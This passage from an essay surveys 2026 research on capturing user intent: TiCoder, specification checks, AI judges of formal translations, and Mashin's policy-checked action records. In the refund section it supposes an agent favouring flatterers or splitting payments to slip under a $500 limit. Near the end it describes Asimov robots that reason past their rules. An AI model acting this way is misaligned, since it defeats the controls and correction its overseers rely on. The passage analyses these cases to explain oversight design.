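Some researchers are trying to turn requests like the engineer's into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates the problem with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, but another would want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code for the first reading without mentioning the second. A specification for the second must require that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original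 list is in the result.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, checks for such ambiguities before choosing a program. A language model writes several candidate programs for one request, and TiCoder finds inputs on which they give different answers. For example, if a user requests the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the answer is no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. Lahiri calls the study small, and it used short benchmark problems.

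Language models can also write general conditions of the kind the librarian needed. When tested on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, these conditions caught only one in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed.

Lahiri measures the quality of a specification by two properties. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. One specification for finding the elements shared by two lists required everything in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Suppose we know that the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. The specification accepts 2, 3, so it passes as sound. But if we change the result to 2 alone, it accepts that too, although 3 is missing, so it is incomplete. Human experts had rated this specification "strong", but an automatic check found the fault.

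The check compares the specification with examples of correct results, which somebody has to approve. Lahiri acknowledges that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In TiCoder, the user decides, one example at a time, whether the text has captured her intent.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Intention Is All You Need* that forming an intention is itself very hard, and that AI systems often supply intentions as well as carrying them out. In one study he cites, consultants who used ChatGPT typically kept about 90% of its response in the work they submitted. In another, with 1,506 participants, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's opinions.

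So when TiCoder asks about 2, 2, the user may be deciding on the spot what she wants, like the woman whose friend held up *The Odyssey*. That is fine if the question shows her a real choice. But the system chooses which questions to ask, and it can ask only about differences between the programs it has generated. If every candidate program rests on the same wrong assumption, the system won't ask about it.

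### Asking another model

People can't approve examples for every specification that AI systems now write, so researchers have begun to use language models as judges. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,234 pairs, each an English requirement and a formal text meant to express it. These included 182 deliberately mismatched pairs for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In all 182 cases the program still passed verification, because the English requirement is not part of the verifier's input.

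Amster and colleagues use a tool that checks in two steps whether a formal text matches a requirement. One model translates the formal text into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares this translation with the requirement. They suspected that if one model were given both texts, reading "sort a list" would bias it toward interpreting the formal text as a description of sorting.

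One requirement, for instance, was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal text defined the result as every element except the last. For the list 5, 6, 7, the result would be 5, 6 instead of 6, 7. The first model therefore described a method that removes the last element, and the second detected the difference.

Each judge's score is the average of how often it accepted faithful texts and how often it rejected unfaithful ones. A single model that saw both texts scored between 80% and 84%, depending on the formal language. Giving it a list of rewordings that make no difference raised this to between 83% and 89%, and the two-step tool scored between 88% and 93%. Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful texts. In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, the tool missed more faults than the single model with the list, rejecting 88% of unfaithful statements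 compared with the model's 96%.

The researchers use the second model to judge whether the text captured the requirement, and they use their own labels to determine whether that model was right. At neither step do they ask the person who wrote the requirement what she meant. If a programmer wrote "remove the front element" when she meant the last one, the second model would reject the text that does what she wanted.

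A system that relies on what people usually mean may also "correct" a statement that someone intended as written. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that a tool called Monty turned English statements about programs into suitable formal ones 89.7% of the time with one language model and 75.7% with another. Monty did worse when the English statement was wrong. The models seemed biased towards statements that look valid, which is unhelpful to someone who wants to write down a false claim in order to find a bug.

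Judges also make mistakes, and it takes further judges to find them. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it means what its author intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) therefore required two AI judges, from different companies' model families, to agree that each translation was faithful. Other AI systems then reviewed the rejections, using a review process that had been tested against human labels. For most of the systems tested, at least 78% of the rejected translations were wrong. But for two models, only 4 of 54 rejections were translation errors, and most of the rest were the judges' mistakes. The paper also found that giving a model Lean's error messages increased the number of its statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of that increase came from statements that failed the faithfulness check.

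Even the reference answers may be unreliable. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents checked 161 Lean specifications that a benchmark treated as correct. The agents flagged 80 at least once, and in 21 cases the fault was a wrong interpretation of the task. Many of the other faults came from quirks of the language. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for whole numbers never goes below zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. A specification that uses it to define profit as income minus costs cannot represent a loss.

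### Different words for the same aim

An AI system that follows intent should respond to what people want, however they phrase it. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measure this in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* by dividing the variation in a model's answers into three parts: variation due to differences in what people want, variation due to differences in wording, and variation that remains even when the wording stays the same.

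Suppose our engineer asks what clock speed to use. In two differently worded messages, she asks for the highest safe speed, and the model answers 40 and 44 megahertz. In two others, she asks for the speed that saves the most battery, and it answers 20 and 24. The average answers for the two aims, 42 and 22, are each 10 away from the overall average of 32, which gives a variance of 100. Within each pair, the answers are 2 away from their average, which gives a variance of 4. If the model always answers the same message in the same way, there is no remainder, and her aim accounts for 100 of the total variance of 104, or about 96%.

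Kunievsky and Evans produced different wordings of one request by having it translated through a series of languages and back into English. They tested five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. Larger models usually responded more to differences in aim, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

Kunievsky and Evans leave it to an "evaluator" to decide which messages share an aim, and the evaluator may be any fixed rule for sorting requests. They also suggest that two requests have the same intent if they reliably get the same spread of answers from the model. By that standard, "Will a fair coin land heads or tails?" has the same intent as asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, provided that both ask for a 1 or a 0. But people asking these two questions want to know different things. And if the model's own answers determined which requests share an intent, answering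 two requests differently would show that their intents differed, so it could never count as misunderstanding one of them. The measurement therefore needs an evaluator who is independent of the model and already knows what people want.

### Intents as records

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) uses "intent" to mean something much simpler, a record of a program's proposed action. McCann works at Mashin, a company that has built a programming language around the idea. Programs in this language can do any calculation, but they can't send an email or make a payment directly. They can only produce a record of the action, its target, details and context.

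Suppose a company's AI agent handles refunds and proposes to pay a customer $620. A separate part of the system checks the proposal against the company's policy. It can allow the payment, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. In each case, it adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

According to Rice's theorem, no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will always stay within a refund limit. Checking each refund as it is requested avoids this problem, because it only requires comparing two numbers, such as a $620 refund and a $500 limit. In a simulation with 200 refund requests, the agent's program produced 847 records. The system allowed 423, refused 312 and passed 112 to a person. McCann then replayed the records with a limit of $1,000 instead of $500 and found that 89 of the refused actions would have gone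 ahead.

McCann has also used a proof assistant to verify that no action can bypass the check, provided that the underlying software and hardware work correctly. This formally guarantees safety only in a narrow sense, because the proof doesn't cover whether the policy is right. McCann lists that question as outside the model's scope, along with what an AI system believes or intends. The people who write the policy decide what it should allow, without anyone having to determine what the agent is aiming at.

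We can't settle that from the records either. An agent might pay a customer $400 because he returned a broken kettle or because it has learned to favour people who flatter it, and the record could be the same in both cases, just as a film might show no difference between the two drivers' arms. McCann acknowledges that a program can carry out a harmful plan if the policy permits every step. If the limit is $500 per payment, three payments of $400 to the same person could all pass. A rule that also counts earlier payments would stop this, but whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the problem.

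So "intent" here doesn't mean an aim. The approach is still useful, because a company may care more about preventing large unauthorized payments than about knowing why an agent proposed them.

### Letter and spirit

Most people instruct AI systems in ordinary language, and developers publish rules for how the systems should interpret it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate.

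The document ranks instructions by source. A few basic rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, then instructions from the developers who build products with the model, then those from users, and finally defaults such as avoiding swearing. An instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with the letter or the implied intent of a higher one. The assistant can also set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. Our chip-designing system lacked this kind of rule, although the ranking mainly settles conflicts between people and does less to settle conflicts between one person's words and her aim.

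OpenAI compares the document with a constitution, which needs interpretation and rulings because no text can anticipate every case. The document's worked examples of good and bad replies serve rather like precedents. This is close to the public-rules view, since outsiders can read the text and argue that a reply broke it. But OpenAI also instructs the assistant to look for "underlying intent", so the rules don't replace the user's aim with a conventional meaning the way contract law replaced Zehmer's.

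When a user makes a request, the assistant decides what she meant, and she finds out afterwards whether it was right. OpenAI's staff decide whether the document captures what the company wants. Anyone there can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models comply with the document. If training makes a model behave differently from the document, the company treats this as a serious bug, but it may correct either the behaviour or the document. In Turner's terms, the text doesn't have complete governance over the model; the company's view of how its models ought to behave governs both the text and the model.

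That view keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an 18 August 2026 revision that, among other things, clarifies how assistants should treat false premises.

Following the spirit of a rule can also be dangerous. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that a system like the Model Spec needs this approach to work well, and that language models are good at working out what people mean. But he expects trouble when a very capable system comes under pressure from clever arguments. He mentions Isaac Asimov's fiction as a warning. Some of Asimov's robots start from a rule against harming any human, reason their way to a duty to protect humanity as a whole, and then put that duty above the original rule.

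OpenAI has limited this danger by not letting users or developers override its most basic rules, and by telling the model to default to inaction when two of them conflict. A model that followed only the letter of those rules would be harder to argue out of them, but more likely to delete the files when asked to clean up a desktop.
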